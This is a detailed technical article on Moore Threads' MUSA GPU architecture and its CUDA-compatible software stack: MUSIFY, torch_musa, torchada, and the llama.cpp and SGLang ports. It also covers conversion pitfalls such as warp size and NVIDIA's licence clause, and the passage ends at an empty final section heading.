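# Moore Threads' MUSA architecture and its CUDA-compatible software

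## CUDA lock-in and the MUSA architecture since 2020

MUSA (Meta-computing Unified System Architecture) is the chip architecture of Moore Threads (摩尔线程), a Beijing company that designs graphics processors (GPUs). The name also covers the software platform for programming those chips. Both closely follow CUDA, the platform that the American chipmaker NVIDIA introduced in 2006 for programming its own GPUs. Most AI and scientific software for GPUs is written for CUDA, and Moore Threads deliberately made MUSA similar so that the owners of that software could move it to Chinese hardware without rewriting all of it.

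### What CUDA contains and why leaving it is costly

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires running the same short calculation for every pixel. The design also suits matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's running time. Programmers use a GPU by writing a kernel, a function that many threads execute at once, each on its own piece of the data. To add two lists of a million numbers, the kernel only has to add one pair. The GPU runs a million threads, and each uses its index to find its pair. The hardware handles threads in groups called warps (32 threads on NVIDIA's GPUs), and the threads in a warp execute an instruction together.

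An ordinary program on the computer's main processor, the CPU, has to reserve memory on the GPU, copy the data there, launch the kernel and fetch the result. CUDA includes extensions to the C++ language for writing kernels, a compiler, a driver, and a runtime library with functions that reserve memory, copy data and launch kernels. NVIDIA also provides libraries of ready-made kernels for common jobs, along with debuggers and profilers, which measure where a program spends its time.

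CUDA lock-in is the difficulty of leaving NVIDIA hardware once code and people depend on CUDA. The most visible obstacle is source code. A CUDA program calls NVIDIA's functions by name (`cudaMalloc` to reserve memory, for instance), so it won't compile for another company's chip until someone renames the calls or supplies functions that behave the same way. Renaming is mostly mechanical, but some programs contain passages in PTX, the intermediate instruction format that NVIDIA's compiler produces before machine code, and a programmer usually has to rewrite those.

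Libraries are a harder problem. A competent programmer can write a matrix multiplication function with the same name and arguments as NVIDIA's in an afternoon, but making it as fast takes specialists who tune it for each chip, number format and common matrix shape. NVIDIA has been doing this tuning for nearly two decades.

Compiled programs pose a different problem, because the customer often has no source code to convert. A compiled CUDA program contains PTX, machine code for particular NVIDIA chips, or both. NVIDIA's driver can turn PTX into machine code even for GPUs released after the program, but only for NVIDIA's own GPUs. A rival needs binary compatibility to run such a program unchanged. Moore Threads built MUSA around the more modest goal of source compatibility, which is the ability to run a program after converting or recompiling its code.

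Developers' experience with NVIDIA's tools also makes it harder to leave CUDA. Someone who has used NVIDIA's profiler for ten years has a good idea how to fix a slow kernel, but would have to relearn much of that on a new platform. 摩尔线程's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing in late 2025, concludes that NVIDIA's ecosystem is hard to overtake, so newcomers that stay compatible with it have the best chance of growing quickly.

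### A company of former NVIDIA staff

Moore Threads' founders and head of software development knew CUDA and its customers from working at NVIDIA. Zhang Jianzhong, who founded the company in June 2020, had worked at NVIDIA since 2006, as a global vice-president and general manager for Greater China. He left in September 2020, and Moore Threads began operating the next month. According to its prospectus, co-founders Zhou Yuan, Zhang Yubo and Wang Dong had also worked at NVIDIA, and the head of software development spent eight years there as a GPU architect.

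In October 2023 the US government put Moore Threads on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the company American technology. This hurt Moore Threads' supply, because the company designs chips but pays others to manufacture them. The same round of export rules stopped NVIDIA from selling its A800 and H800 chips to China, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to consider Moore Threads' products.

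### One chip for AI, graphics, simulation and video

Moore Threads calls its products "full-function GPUs", which it defines as chips that handle AI calculation, graphics, physical simulation and scientific computing, and video encoding and decoding. The definition also requires support for a full range of number formats, from the 64-bit floating-point numbers (FP64) that simulations need to the 8-bit formats (FP8 and INT8) that make AI faster but less precise. Some competitors sell GPUs without graphics hardware, and others make AI-only chips with circuits designed for neural networks.

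The company's own specifications fit this definition rather loosely. Its cards before the MTT S5000, its current data-centre flagship, do not support FP8, and the first two generations also lack the TF32 and BF16 formats common in AI training.

Circuits for drawing triangles do nothing while a language model trains, yet they take up chip area and need drivers. Moore Threads released 24 driver updates in two years for one gaming card, the MTT S80. Designers of an AI-only chip can devote that area and effort to matrix arithmetic, and the chip usually uses less power for the same work. 董 (2026), in *大跌20%，国产算力被错杀了*, compared the MTT S4000 of December 2023, at about 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the Siyuan 590 from the Chinese AI-chip maker Cambricon, at 256 to 345 trillion. Cambricon could already deliver its chip in 2023. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the graphics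 hardware, since the chips differ in many other ways, but it does show the gap in speed that a buyer interested only in AI would have seen.

The gains are easiest to see in robotics, where a developer simulates the robot's movements, renders what its cameras would see, and trains a model on the results. At an investor briefing in September 2026, Zhang Yubo argued that developers otherwise have to switch between three kinds of hardware for this. 中金在线's *摩尔线程上半年营收超去年全年，全国多地万卡集群加速部署商业化全面提速* (2026) reports his argument in a promotional tone, but the point is fair. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to training large models. NVIDIA, which Moore Threads names as the other maker of full-function GPUs, leaves display outputs and ray-tracing units off large training chips such as the H100, and data-centre products now bring Moore Threads nearly all its revenue.

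### From Sudi to Huagang

Moore Threads names its GPU generations after the traditional Ten Scenes of West Lake in Hangzhou. The table gives the year the company completed or released each chip, with memory figures for a single chip.

| Generation | Year | Main products | Number formats | Maximum memory | Link between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudi | 2021 | MTT S10, S30, S50 (desktop); S1000, S2000 (server) | FP32, FP16, INT8 | 16 GB at 136 GB/s | None |
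| Chunxiao | 2022 | MTT S70, S80 (desktop); S3000 (server) | FP32, FP16, INT8 | 32 GB at 448 GB/s | None |
| Quyuan | 2023 | MTT S4000 (AI) | Adds TF32, BF16 | 48 GB at 768 GB/s | 240 GB/s |
| Pinghu | 2024 | MTT S5000 (AI) | Adds FP8 | 80 GB, speed undisclosed | 800 GB/s |
| Huagang (company claims) | Announced December 2025 | Huashan (AI), Lushan (graphics) | FP4 to FP64 | Up to 64 GB teased for Lushan | 1,314 GB/s |

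The first two generations are graphics products that can also do some AI, and later generations shift the emphasis toward AI. Between Quyuan and Pinghu, the number of tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one step, rose from 128 to 512, while the number of general-purpose cores stayed at 8,192 and the counts of the main graphics units didn't change. The link between GPUs more than tripled in speed. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the GPUs training them exchange data constantly, and a slow link leaves them waiting.

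Moore Threads withheld Pinghu's memory speed from its prospectus, but its installation guide *安装 S4000/S5000 3.3.5(Alinux)* includes sample output from a server of eight S5000 cards. The output lists a 640-bit memory connection and a rate of 20,000 MHz. If 20,000 MHz is the data rate of each line, the card can move 640 × 20 ÷ 8 = 1,600 gigabytes per second, about twice the S4000's figure.

Zhang presented Huagang on 20 December 2025, at the company's first developer conference. TechNode reported the main claims as 50% more computing density, ten times the energy efficiency, and clusters of up to 100,000 GPUs. Moore Threads also compared Huashan with NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations and said its arithmetic speed was close to the Blackwell B200's. These are all Moore Threads' own figures, for chips that outsiders could not yet buy. Reports also differed on how many sites Huashan has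 for high-bandwidth memory. Wccftech counted eight, and Gizmochina, which also gave the link speed in the table, counted nine.

Neither Huashan nor Lushan was on sale in early December 2026. Moore Threads originally planned to mass-produce both chips during 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s Moore Threads Unveils Huashan AI Chip*, which cited the South China Morning Post. At the September 2026 briefing, managers said both chips were still in research and development and that they hoped to bring Lushan to market within the year, 中金在线 reported. They said they would announce the sales date later, according to IT之家's *摩尔线程“庐山”GPU首发国产硬件光追，预计年底推出* (2026). By late November there was a teaser for a Lushan reveal on 29 December, according to Downing's *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB* (2026). There was no such date for Huashan, the more important of the two for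 AI, and no public sign of deliveries.

Moore Threads currently ships Pinghu, the chip in its S5000 card. *利好！国产GPU龙头摩尔线程，20000卡全功能GPU产品交付，将主要用于大模型训练* (张, 2026) reports that the company announced on 6 December 2026 that it had delivered 20,000 S5000 cards for a single cluster, its largest such order so far. Pinghu's successor may take time to ship in volume, since Pinghu dates from 2024 but large-scale S5000 deliveries began only in June 2025, according to 董.

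### The MUSA SDK beside CUDA

MUSA's software comes as the MUSA SDK, a package of compiler, runtime, libraries and tools. Moore Threads doesn't sell the SDK separately from its chips. Most parts of the SDK have a direct NVIDIA counterpart, usually with a name that differs by a letter or two.

| MUSA part | CUDA counterpart | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| mcc | nvcc | Compiles source code for CPU and GPU |
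| MUSA runtime | CUDA runtime | Reserves GPU memory, copies data, launches kernels |
| muBLAS | cuBLAS | Matrix and vector arithmetic |
| muDNN | cuDNN | Neural-network operations such as convolution |
| muFFT | cuFFT | Fourier transforms, used in signal processing and physics |
| muThrust | Thrust | General algorithms such as sorting and summing |
| MCCL | NCCL | Exchanges data among GPUs |
| MUTLASS | CUTLASS | Templates for building custom matrix kernels |

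For AI, the most important libraries are muBLAS, muDNN and MCCL. A program that trains a model on many GPUs spends its time multiplying matrices and combining the results across chips, so a weakness in any of these libraries slows the software that depends on it. MUTLASS lets programmers assemble a kernel from prepared pieces when no function in muBLAS or muDNN matches their calculation. muThrust handles more basic tasks, but plenty of scientific code relies on its CUDA original.

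The SDK also has libraries for random numbers, sparse matrices and equation solving, an interface for profilers, and MUSIFY, a tool that converts CUDA source code to MUSA. The matching names help programmers who know CUDA guess where to look, though a library may lack some functions of its CUDA counterpart or run more slowly.

Version 4.3.5 of the SDK, with components built in January 2026, supports the MTT S4000 and S5000. Moore Threads' installation guide lists most of the mathematical libraries as built for hardware versions 2.2 and 3.1, but MCCL only for 3.1, which is the S5000. The component list doesn't include MUTLASS, which Moore Threads publishes separately. There is probably a newer SDK. The company has moved its 4.3.5 guide to the historical section of its documentation site, and Xu reports in *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance*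 that it had already announced MUSA 5.0 at the December 2025 conference.

The addition of two lists shows how the parts work together. Here is the kernel:

```cpp
__global__ void add(const float *a, const float *b, float *c, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

These lines are the same in CUDA and MUSA. The differences are in the surrounding CPU code, where the programmer writes `musaMalloc` and `musaMemcpy` instead of `cudaMalloc` and `cudaMemcpy`. The mcc compiler then separates the CPU code from the kernel. It translates the CPU code into CPU instructions and the kernel into instructions for a chosen Moore Threads chip, and packs both into one executable file.

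When the user starts the program, the runtime requests GPU memory from the driver and copies the lists there. The program then launches the kernel in blocks of threads, and the programmer picks the block size. With 256 threads per block, a million additions need 3,907 blocks. That makes 1,000,192 threads, 192 more than needed, so the kernel checks that `i` is below `n`. Each of the S5000's 56 multiprocessors has room for 3,072 threads, or 12 of these blocks. The GPU therefore holds at most 672 blocks at a time and starts the others as those finish.

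Inside a multiprocessor, each block runs as eight warps of 32 threads. The S5000's warp size matches NVIDIA's, which helps anyone moving code because many hand-tuned CUDA kernels pass values between the threads of a warp and hard-code the number 32. After the last block finishes, the program copies the sums back to the CPU's memory.

An executable that NVIDIA's compiler built from the same kernel would fail at the first step on a machine with a Moore Threads GPU, because it requires NVIDIA's driver and its GPU code is in PTX or NVIDIA machine code. Its owner would need the source code to rebuild it for the Moore Threads GPU.

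## Converting CUDA source code with MUSIFY, 2023 to 2025

Anyone who has the source code of a CUDA program can use MUSIFY to convert it for Moore Threads' GPUs, and the company has long promised that this is easy. In November 2022 it advertised the MTT S3000 server card as compatible with CUDA, according to the Chinese news site 环球网. When the MTT S4000 came out in December 2023, the company claimed full compatibility with CUDA and code conversion at "zero cost of migration", according to TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI* (2023).

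TechPowerUp took "zero cost" to mean that converted programs lose no speed, but the phrase could equally mean that conversion takes no work. On its S4000 page, Moore Threads wrote only that CUDA programs migrate "smoothly" with MUSIFY, and on its page for the newer MTT S5000, it offers "near-zero-effort" migration. MUSIFY removes a lot of tedious work, but "zero cost" is wrong for CUDA programs in general, whether it refers to speed or effort.

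### How musify-text works

Developers run MUSIFY as a command-line program called musify-text. Moore Threads' guide to the tool, *Musify工具的安装和使用*, suggests running it on every file in a project with an extension such as `.cu`, `.cuh`, `.cpp` or `.h`. The program replaces each CUDA name it finds with the corresponding MUSA name from a mapping table. Developers can specify the mapping with an option. By default, musify-text writes the converted code to new files, but it can change the originals instead.

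The installation steps include two Python libraries for the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which finds many fixed strings in a single pass through a text. This suggests that musify-text treats a program as plain text and doesn't analyse its structure as a compiler would. The tool is quick, since in the guide's example, from November 2023, it starts on the second of two files a millisecond after the first. It can also turn MUSA names back into CUDA names, which helps a team that wants to keep using both kinds of hardware.

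Here is the CPU code for the earlier example, the addition of two lists, shortened to one input list:

```cpp
#include <cuda_runtime.h>

cudaMalloc(&d_a, bytes);                              // reserve GPU memory
cudaMemcpy(d_a, a, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);    // copy the list to the GPU
add<<<3907, 256>>>(d_a, d_b, d_c, n);                 // launch the kernel
cudaMemcpy(c, d_c, bytes, cudaMemcpyDeviceToHost);    // copy the sums back
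```

After conversion it becomes:

```cpp
#include <musa_runtime.h>

musaMalloc(&d_a, bytes);
musaMemcpy(d_a, a, bytes, musaMemcpyHostToDevice);
add<<<3907, 256>>>(d_a, d_b, d_c, n);
musaMemcpy(c, d_c, bytes, musaMemcpyDeviceToHost);
```

The header file, the two functions and the two copy-direction constants have new names. The kernel stays the same, and so does the launch line, including the triple angle brackets and the 256 threads per block. The arguments also keep their order, so a simple replacement works.

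The developer then has to compile the result with mcc. If the file still ends in `.cu`, the option `-x musa` identifies it as MUSA code. Moore Threads' *MCC User Manual* also describes a "CUDA wrapper" mode, in which mcc accepts the original CUDA names and links the program to a library called `libcuda2musa`. This mode makes the renaming unnecessary, but the developer still needs the source code and has to compile it.

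Tom's Hardware's *China's Moore Threads polishes homegrown CUDA alternative* guessed that MUSIFY works "likely by translating PTX code at runtime", like ZLUDA, an open-source project for running CUDA programs on other companies' GPUs. Moore Threads' documentation contradicts this. musify-text converts source code before compilation, and the mcc manual lists neither PTX nor NVIDIA machine code as an input. MUSIFY therefore offers only source compatibility, whereas ZLUDA aims for binary compatibility.

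### What renaming cannot fix

A renamed call works only if MUSA has a function that does the same job. According to the mcc manual, MUSA matches CUDA 11.4, which dates from 2021. The manual seems to predate the S5000, so the current compiler may well support more. But NVIDIA had reached CUDA 13.3 by May 2026.

Libraries can also differ in their overall design. MUTLASS, the counterpart of NVIDIA's CUTLASS templates for matrix kernels, uses a component that NVIDIA introduced in CUTLASS 3. Its developers warn in the README that this makes it incompatible with most CUTLASS 2 implementations. A programmer with older CUTLASS code would have to restructure it first, which can't be done by replacing names from a list.

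Programmers often embed PTX to control tensor cores directly, and the code that replaces it on a Moore Threads chip can look quite different. For the S5000's generation, Moore Threads' *TME/TCE API Reference* lists dedicated functions for matrix multiplication and warns programmers not to reuse the argument lists of CUDA's versions. Each function requires a particular arrangement of data across the GPU's registers, so a programmer converting the code has to understand both Nvidia's arrangement and Moore Threads'.

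If a program relies on a supplier's compiled CUDA library, the program's owner has to persuade the supplier to make a MUSA version, or find or write a substitute.

A program that converts and compiles without errors may still rely on hardware features that a Moore Threads chip lacks. The company's first chips, the Sudi generation, have no circuits for 64-bit floating-point numbers. The compiler replaces each operation on these numbers with a software routine, which makes programs larger and compilation slow. A physics simulation that uses 64-bit numbers would probably run on a Sudi card, but too slowly for nearly all users.

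### A sum that goes wrong when the warp size changes

The size of a warp is a more treacherous assumption, because it can change a program's results without causing an error message. CUDA programmers often add up numbers by passing them between the threads of a warp:

```cpp
for (int step = 16; step > 0; step /= 2)
    x += __shfl_down_sync(0xffffffff, x, step);
if (threadIdx.x % warpSize == 0) atomicAdd(total, x);
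```

Each thread starts with one number, `x`. In the first round, every thread adds to `x` the number held by the thread 16 places further along. The distance then shrinks to 8, 4, 2 and 1. After five rounds, thread 0 has the sum for threads 0 to 31. In the last line, the first thread of each warp adds its result to the total.

Suppose a block has 128 threads and each holds the number 1, so the correct sum is 128. On an NVIDIA GPU, the block consists of four warps, and each contributes 32. On a chip with 128 threads per warp, the block is a single warp. Thread 0 still adds up only 32 numbers in five rounds, and no other thread contributes to the total, so the program outputs 32. The general result is 32 × 128 ÷ *W*, where *W* is the warp size. With the 64-thread warps common on AMD's data-centre GPUs, the result would be 64.

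(The mask `0xffffffff` also has room for only 32 threads, so a chip with larger warps might fail in some other way.)

The fault occurs because the loop assumes a warp size of 32, while the last line uses the chip's actual warp size. A programmer can fix this by starting the loop at half the actual warp size, which means seven rounds for 128 threads, or by writing 32 in the last line too. With the second fix, threads 0, 32, 64 and 96 each contribute 32, and the total is correct.

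This matters for MUSA because its generations differ:

| Generation | Compiler target | Threads per warp |
|---|---|---|
| Sudi | mp_10 | Unclear |
| Chunxiao | mp_21 | Unclear |
| Quyuan (MTT S4000) | mp_22 | 128 |
| Pinghu (MTT S5000) | mp_31 | 32 |

The figure for Quyuan comes from *MTT S4000 GEMM 优化全实现* (2026), a post on Moore Threads' developer blog about writing a fast matrix multiplication for the S4000. The post also shows how assuming the wrong warp size can slow a program even when its results are correct. The developer began with 16 × 16 × 16 blocks of numbers, which are usual on NVIDIA's tensor cores and occupy 32 threads. On the S4000, that left 96 of every 128 threads idle.

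In the SDK's header files, the developer found an instruction for blocks of 32 × 32 × 16, which keeps all 128 threads busy and does 32,768 calculations at a time instead of 8,192. Switching to it raised the speed from 10,683 to 26,274 billion operations per second. Further tuning doubled that to 53,573 billion, though part of the gain came from a shortcut that relied on the test reusing the same input. The hand-written kernel was still only 62% as fast as Moore Threads' own muBLAS library, which reaches about 86,000 billion.

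The starting version of that kernel ran at 3,640 billion operations per second, less than a twentieth of muBLAS's speed. An untuned kernel is slow on any GPU, so CUDA habits explain at most part of the gap. Still, the gap makes the claim of "no performance penalty" hard to believe for programs with custom kernels. Programs that leave most of their computation to muBLAS should do much better.

The S5000's return to 32 threads removes this particular trap, but it also means that kernels tuned for the S4000 may need tuning again.

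### The llama.cpp port

llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own computer, is a good real test because it includes many custom CUDA kernels. Xiaodong Ye of Moore Threads began adding support for the company's GPUs in 2024. As Ye, in *feat: Support Moore Threads GPU*, shows, most of the work resembled what musify-text does. Ye added a list of about 120 replacements to a shared header file, such as `cudaMalloc` to `musaMalloc` and `cublasCreate` to `mublasCreate`. The compiler applies them while it builds the program, so the CUDA files keep their original names and serve both companies' GPUs. llama.cpp already supported AMD's GPUs in the same way.

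Some CUDA names had no exact MUSA equivalent. CUDA has one setting for default matrix multiplication and another that requests tensor cores, and Ye mapped both to the same muBLAS setting. A tool that used such a table to convert MUSA code back to CUDA couldn't recover which of the two the programmer originally wrote.

Ye also had to write replacements for three functions that handle four 8-bit numbers at once. Two of them compare numbers and were straightforward to replace. For the third, `__vsub4`, Ye used a similar subtraction function that treats overflow differently, at least in CUDA. A signed 8-bit number only goes up to 127, so for 100 − (−100) the original function wraps around to −56, while the substitute stops at 127. The difference is harmless as long as llama.cpp's numbers stay small enough to avoid overflow, which a developer has to verify.

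The first version lacked some features. Ye switched off a memory pool based on virtual addresses and used a simpler method for copying some data between GPUs. In one routine that multiplies many matrices in a single call, Ye inserted a check that always fails and stops the program. The build settings also needed changes, and at first they targeted only the S4000's generation.

Support for the S5000's generation followed in 2025. In the new build instructions from *musa: support new arch mp_31 and update doc*, Ye wrote that most CUDA compilation options should also work for MUSA but that nobody had tested them thoroughly.

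The warp size caused trouble soon afterwards. In *musa: override warp_size of musa device to 32*, the contributor yeahdongcn (2025) first proposed a fixed value of 32 for a single function, which multiplies a matrix by a vector. The final change, which another developer approved on 18 March 2025, applied 32 to every MUSA GPU, regardless of the warp size the hardware reported. Like writing 32 in the last line of the sum above, this makes the program consistent with kernels built around groups of 32 threads, but it does not fill the S4000's larger warps.

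Users of llama.cpp see none of this work and simply build the program with one extra option. Moore Threads' side had to supply someone who knew both platforms, and that person's work continued into the following year. Renaming accounted for the most lines in the first change but was probably the easiest part.

### AMD's HIPIFY

AMD has a similar tool for its own GPUs, HIPIFY, and is more candid about its limits. One version, hipify-clang, parses the code as a compiler does. The other, hipify-perl, mostly replaces names, which makes it more like musify-text, and AMD recommends it for simple programs. AMD's *HIPIFY Documentation* (2026) warns that neither version converts everything, that libraries without an AMD equivalent need other solutions, and that code tuned for NVIDIA's GPUs may need more work to run fast. Developers should review and test the result.

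The same document has nearly 400 pages of tables showing which CUDA functions AMD supports. These are more useful to a buyer than a promise of zero cost, because a team can check its program against them and estimate the work before it buys any hardware.

### NVIDIA's licence and Moore Threads' reply

In early March 2024 a software engineer known as Longhorn drew attention to a clause in the licence that users accept when they install CUDA. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* suggested that the clause targeted ZLUDA and perhaps some Chinese GPU makers. The files installed with CUDA 11.6 and later versions already contained the clause, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms* traced it to the 2021 online licence.

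NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) still contains the clause, as number 8 of its limitations. It prohibits users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the output of NVIDIA's development kit "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Such output most obviously includes compiled programs containing PTX or machine code.

Moore Threads responded within days. 环球网's *摩尔线程声明:MUSA/MUSIFY未受英伟达CUDA兼容条款影响,开发者可放心使用* (2024) reported on 6 March that the company said MUSA was entirely its own intellectual property and did not depend on CUDA. The company added that MUSIFY starts from C++ source code, and that the clause therefore affected neither product and developers could use both without worry.

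Moore Threads has a good argument that using musify-text doesn't breach this clause. The tool works only on source code, which the developer writes, and not on the output of NVIDIA's compiler. NVIDIA's licence also confirms that developers own their applications. Someone who converts a program without decompiling anything doesn't do what the clause describes. A tool that took apart compiled CUDA programs to run them on Moore Threads' GPUs would be much more likely to breach it.

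The company's assurance does not cover other parts of the licence that could matter. NVIDIA licenses the kit for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". A team that develops and tests in CUDA while planning from the start to ship a MUSA version might breach this term, even if it never decompiles anything. NVIDIA also forbids users to copy or modify most of the kit, so a project that contains pieces of NVIDIA's files may not be allowed to convert them.

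No court appears to have ruled on any of this for MUSIFY or a similar tool. It's also unclear whether a rival may copy the design of CUDA's functions. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court found that Google's copying of Java's function declarations was fair use. That helps makers of compatible platforms, but the decision rested on the facts of that case and doesn't bind courts in China. NVIDIA's licence specifies Delaware law and courts in Santa Clara County, California, and it's uncertain how much effect a judgment there could have on a developer working in China.

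## PyTorch, model serving and AI-written kernels, 2023 to 2026

Most AI developers work in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework for building and training neural networks. They never call `cudaMalloc` or write a kernel, so they have little direct use for MUSIFY. A PyTorch program applies operators, such as matrix multiplication, to tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. PyTorch picks the kernels that carry out each operator. On an NVIDIA GPU these are CUDA kernels, many of them from NVIDIA's libraries, but the developer's own code may mention CUDA only in the device name "cuda".

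Moore Threads can therefore offer compatibility one level above CUDA code. If it supplies a kernel for every operator, a PyTorch program can run on its GPUs without anyone converting CUDA source. Since 2023, the company has published a plugin for this called torch_musa.

### One multiplication through torch_musa and torchada

This script creates two matrices, moves them to an NVIDIA GPU and multiplies them:

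```python
import torch

a = torch.randn(4096, 4096).cuda()
b = torch.randn(4096, 4096).cuda()
c = a @ b
```

According to the README for Moore Threads' *torch_musa*, the user in most cases only has to change "cuda" to "musa", so `.cuda()` becomes `.musa()`. Programs that use several GPUs also have to replace `nccl`, the name of NVIDIA's communication library, with `mccl`. (Owners of the older S80 and S3000 cards can't use this second change, because Moore Threads provides no MCCL for them.)

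PyTorch chooses kernels through its dispatcher, which keeps a table with a row for each operator and a column for each kind of device. PyTorch's developers reserve one column, PrivateUse1, for hardware whose makers maintain their code outside PyTorch. When torch_musa loads, it names this column "musa" and enters its own functions there.

After `.musa()`, both matrices are in the Moore Threads GPU's memory and are labeled "musa". PyTorch translates `@` between two matrices into the operator `mm`. The dispatcher reads the label, finds the torch_musa function in the row for `mm` and the column for PrivateUse1, and calls it. That function reserves memory for the result and calls one of Moore Threads' libraries, which launches the kernel. The result is also labeled "musa", so PyTorch dispatches the next operator on it the same way.

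If torch_musa has no function for an operator, the program stops with an error or the plugin runs the operator on the CPU. Moore Threads has used the CPU for some operators on complex numbers and some Fourier transforms. Running these on the CPU gives the right answer, but the program has to copy the data out of the GPU and back.

Changing "cuda" to "musa" is easy in a five-line script but tedious in a large project, especially if the project must keep working on NVIDIA's GPUs. Moore Threads now recommends an adapter, torchada, that makes most of these changes while the program runs. The user adds `import torchada` at the top and keeps the existing `.cuda()` calls. torchada replaces PyTorch's `.cuda()` function with one that moves the tensor to the "musa" device. torch_musa then handles operations on that tensor, and `a @ b` goes through the dispatcher as before.

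The README for Moore Threads' *torchada* puts the overhead of common redirected calls at under 200 nanoseconds, which is negligible next to the 5,000 to 20,000 nanoseconds needed to launch a kernel. In the example, only the `.cuda()` call adds this overhead, because the tensors being multiplied already carry the right label.

Moore Threads advertises torchada with the words "zero code changes required", but its own instructions list exceptions. A program that checks whether a device's type is "cuda" gets the answer no, because the type is now "musa". A more awkward exception concerns a line that appears in countless PyTorch scripts:

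```python
device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"
```

Moore Threads left `torch.cuda.is_available()` unchanged so that programs can tell MUSA from CUDA. The function returns false on a Moore Threads GPU, so a script that uses it to choose between GPU and CPU selects the CPU. The script then runs without an error message, but far more slowly than expected.

Some PyTorch projects also contain their own CUDA kernels. torchada translates the names in these kernels when it builds them, using more than 380 replacements. MUSIFY uses the same method, so a programmer still has to fix embedded PTX and wrong assumptions about warp size.

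### A plugin that follows PyTorch

Moore Threads has to release a new version of torch_musa for each version of PyTorch it wants to support. The table draws on the torch_musa release notes, the latest of which is *torch_musa Release v2.9.0*.

| torch_musa | Released | PyTorch version | Operators supported | Some of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3.2 | April 2025 | 2.2 | Over 700 | FP8 matrix multiplication |
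| 2.1.0 | July 2025 | 2.5 | Over 930 | Loads automatically with PyTorch |
| 2.5.0 | October 2025 | 2.5 | Over 1,000 | muFFT for Fourier transforms |
| 2.7.0 | November 2025 | 2.7 | Over 1,050 | Saving large models from many GPUs in parallel |
| 2.9.0 | March 2026 | 2.9 | No total given | Some operators for sparse tensors |

The delay shrank in 2025. The April release matched a PyTorch version from January 2024, fifteen months earlier. PyTorch's developers scheduled version 2.9 for 15 October 2025, and Moore Threads had a matching plugin five months later.

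PyTorch then sped up its releases to one every two months in 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *PyTorch 2.14 출시* (2026), and PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.15 on 28 October. In mid-June, the newest version of torch_musa was still 2.9.0, according to releasealert.dev's *MooreThreads/torch_musa*. Unless Moore Threads has released another since, torch_musa is six versions, or about a year, behind PyTorch.

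Projects that need a recent PyTorch can't use an older plugin, and Moore Threads also misses improvements that would help it. PyTorch 2.12, for instance, added a common interface for recording a series of kernels and replaying them with less work for the CPU. The interface covers devices maintained outside PyTorch, but a plugin for version 2.9 can't offer it.

The number of operators is a poor measure of how well each one works. By default, PyTorch runs operators one at a time, in what is called eager execution. Its `torch.compile` function analyses a larger part of the program and merges operators into fewer kernels, which it writes in Triton, a Python-like language that hides many hardware details. Moore Threads maintains its own version of Triton to translate these kernels for its chips, and has supported `torch.compile` since torch_musa 1.3.2. But the notes for 2.9.0 list as a known fault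 that the compiled kernels are slower than those from 2.7.0.

The default precision has also changed between versions. In 2.7.0, Moore Threads turned on TF32 by default, a format that keeps about three significant digits of each input to a multiplication instead of the seven in ordinary 32-bit numbers. In 2.9.0, it returned to full 32-bit arithmetic, and users have to request the faster format. Another setting lets some operators accept 64-bit numbers but calculate with 32 bits, which is a sensible way to get an AI model running but dangerous for a scientific program that needs the extra digits.

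### Code that other projects have accepted

Most companies that serve a language model to customers use a serving program such as SGLang or vLLM rather than PyTorch alone. The program processes requests from many users together and manages the GPU's memory. These programs contain their own kernels and many assumptions about NVIDIA's hardware, so torch_musa doesn't cover everything they need.

Moore Threads can keep a modified copy of such a program or persuade the project's maintainers to accept its changes. A modified copy is quicker to produce, but the company has to update it whenever the original changes. Accepted code reaches users through the normal release, and the maintainers have at least reviewed it.

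By March 2026, the serving programs Xinference, LightLLM and Chitu had merged support through torchada, as had LightX2V, which generates images and video. Moore Threads still listed SGLang and the image generator ComfyUI as "in progress" and did not list vLLM. Hugging Face's widely used libraries Transformers and Accelerate also support MUSA in their normal releases. Users of the latest torch_musa have to install Moore Threads' modified copies of some other libraries, including torchvision and PyTorch Lightning.

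On 24 April 2026, SGLang accepted *Add MUSA backend support for layers and DeepSeek models* (popsiclexu, 2026), a large change that adapted for MUSA the parts of SGLang that run language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was the sixteenth change in a numbered series. torchada handles some of the hardware detection, but most of the work was choosing a MUSA kernel for each operation in the model or finding a way around a missing one.

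MUSA had no kernel for one kind of FP8 matrix multiplication that DeepSeek's attention layers use, so SGLang converts those weights to a 16-bit format when it loads the model, which doubles the memory they take up. popsiclexu also turned off `torch.compile` in one part of the program and rewrote a condition in a Triton kernel because Moore Threads' version of Triton could not handle several `or` operators in a row.

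popsiclexu tested two small models on a single GPU with 200 school-level mathematics questions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite answered 82.0% correctly, and an FP8 version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 66.5%. There are no NVIDIA results beside these, and with 200 questions, chance alone could move each score by five or six points. The tests do show that the code produces sensible answers. They don't show that it can serve V3 or R1, the large models that the change is also meant to support. Each of those has 671 billion parameters, which need about 671 GB in FP8, more than the 640 GB in a server of eight S5000s. Running one means splitting it across at least two servers or compressing it further. popsiclexu left the section for speed tests empty.

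When Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 came out in early 2026, Moore Threads announced support for both on the day of release. This means the company's engineers had the models working on an S5000, but not that a customer could download the standard version of SGLang and do the same, and torchada's list from March suggests that customers still needed software from Moore Threads. I expect most buyers would accept that for a single important model, but it becomes a burden for a team that tries a new model every week.

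### Installing it and finding the gaps

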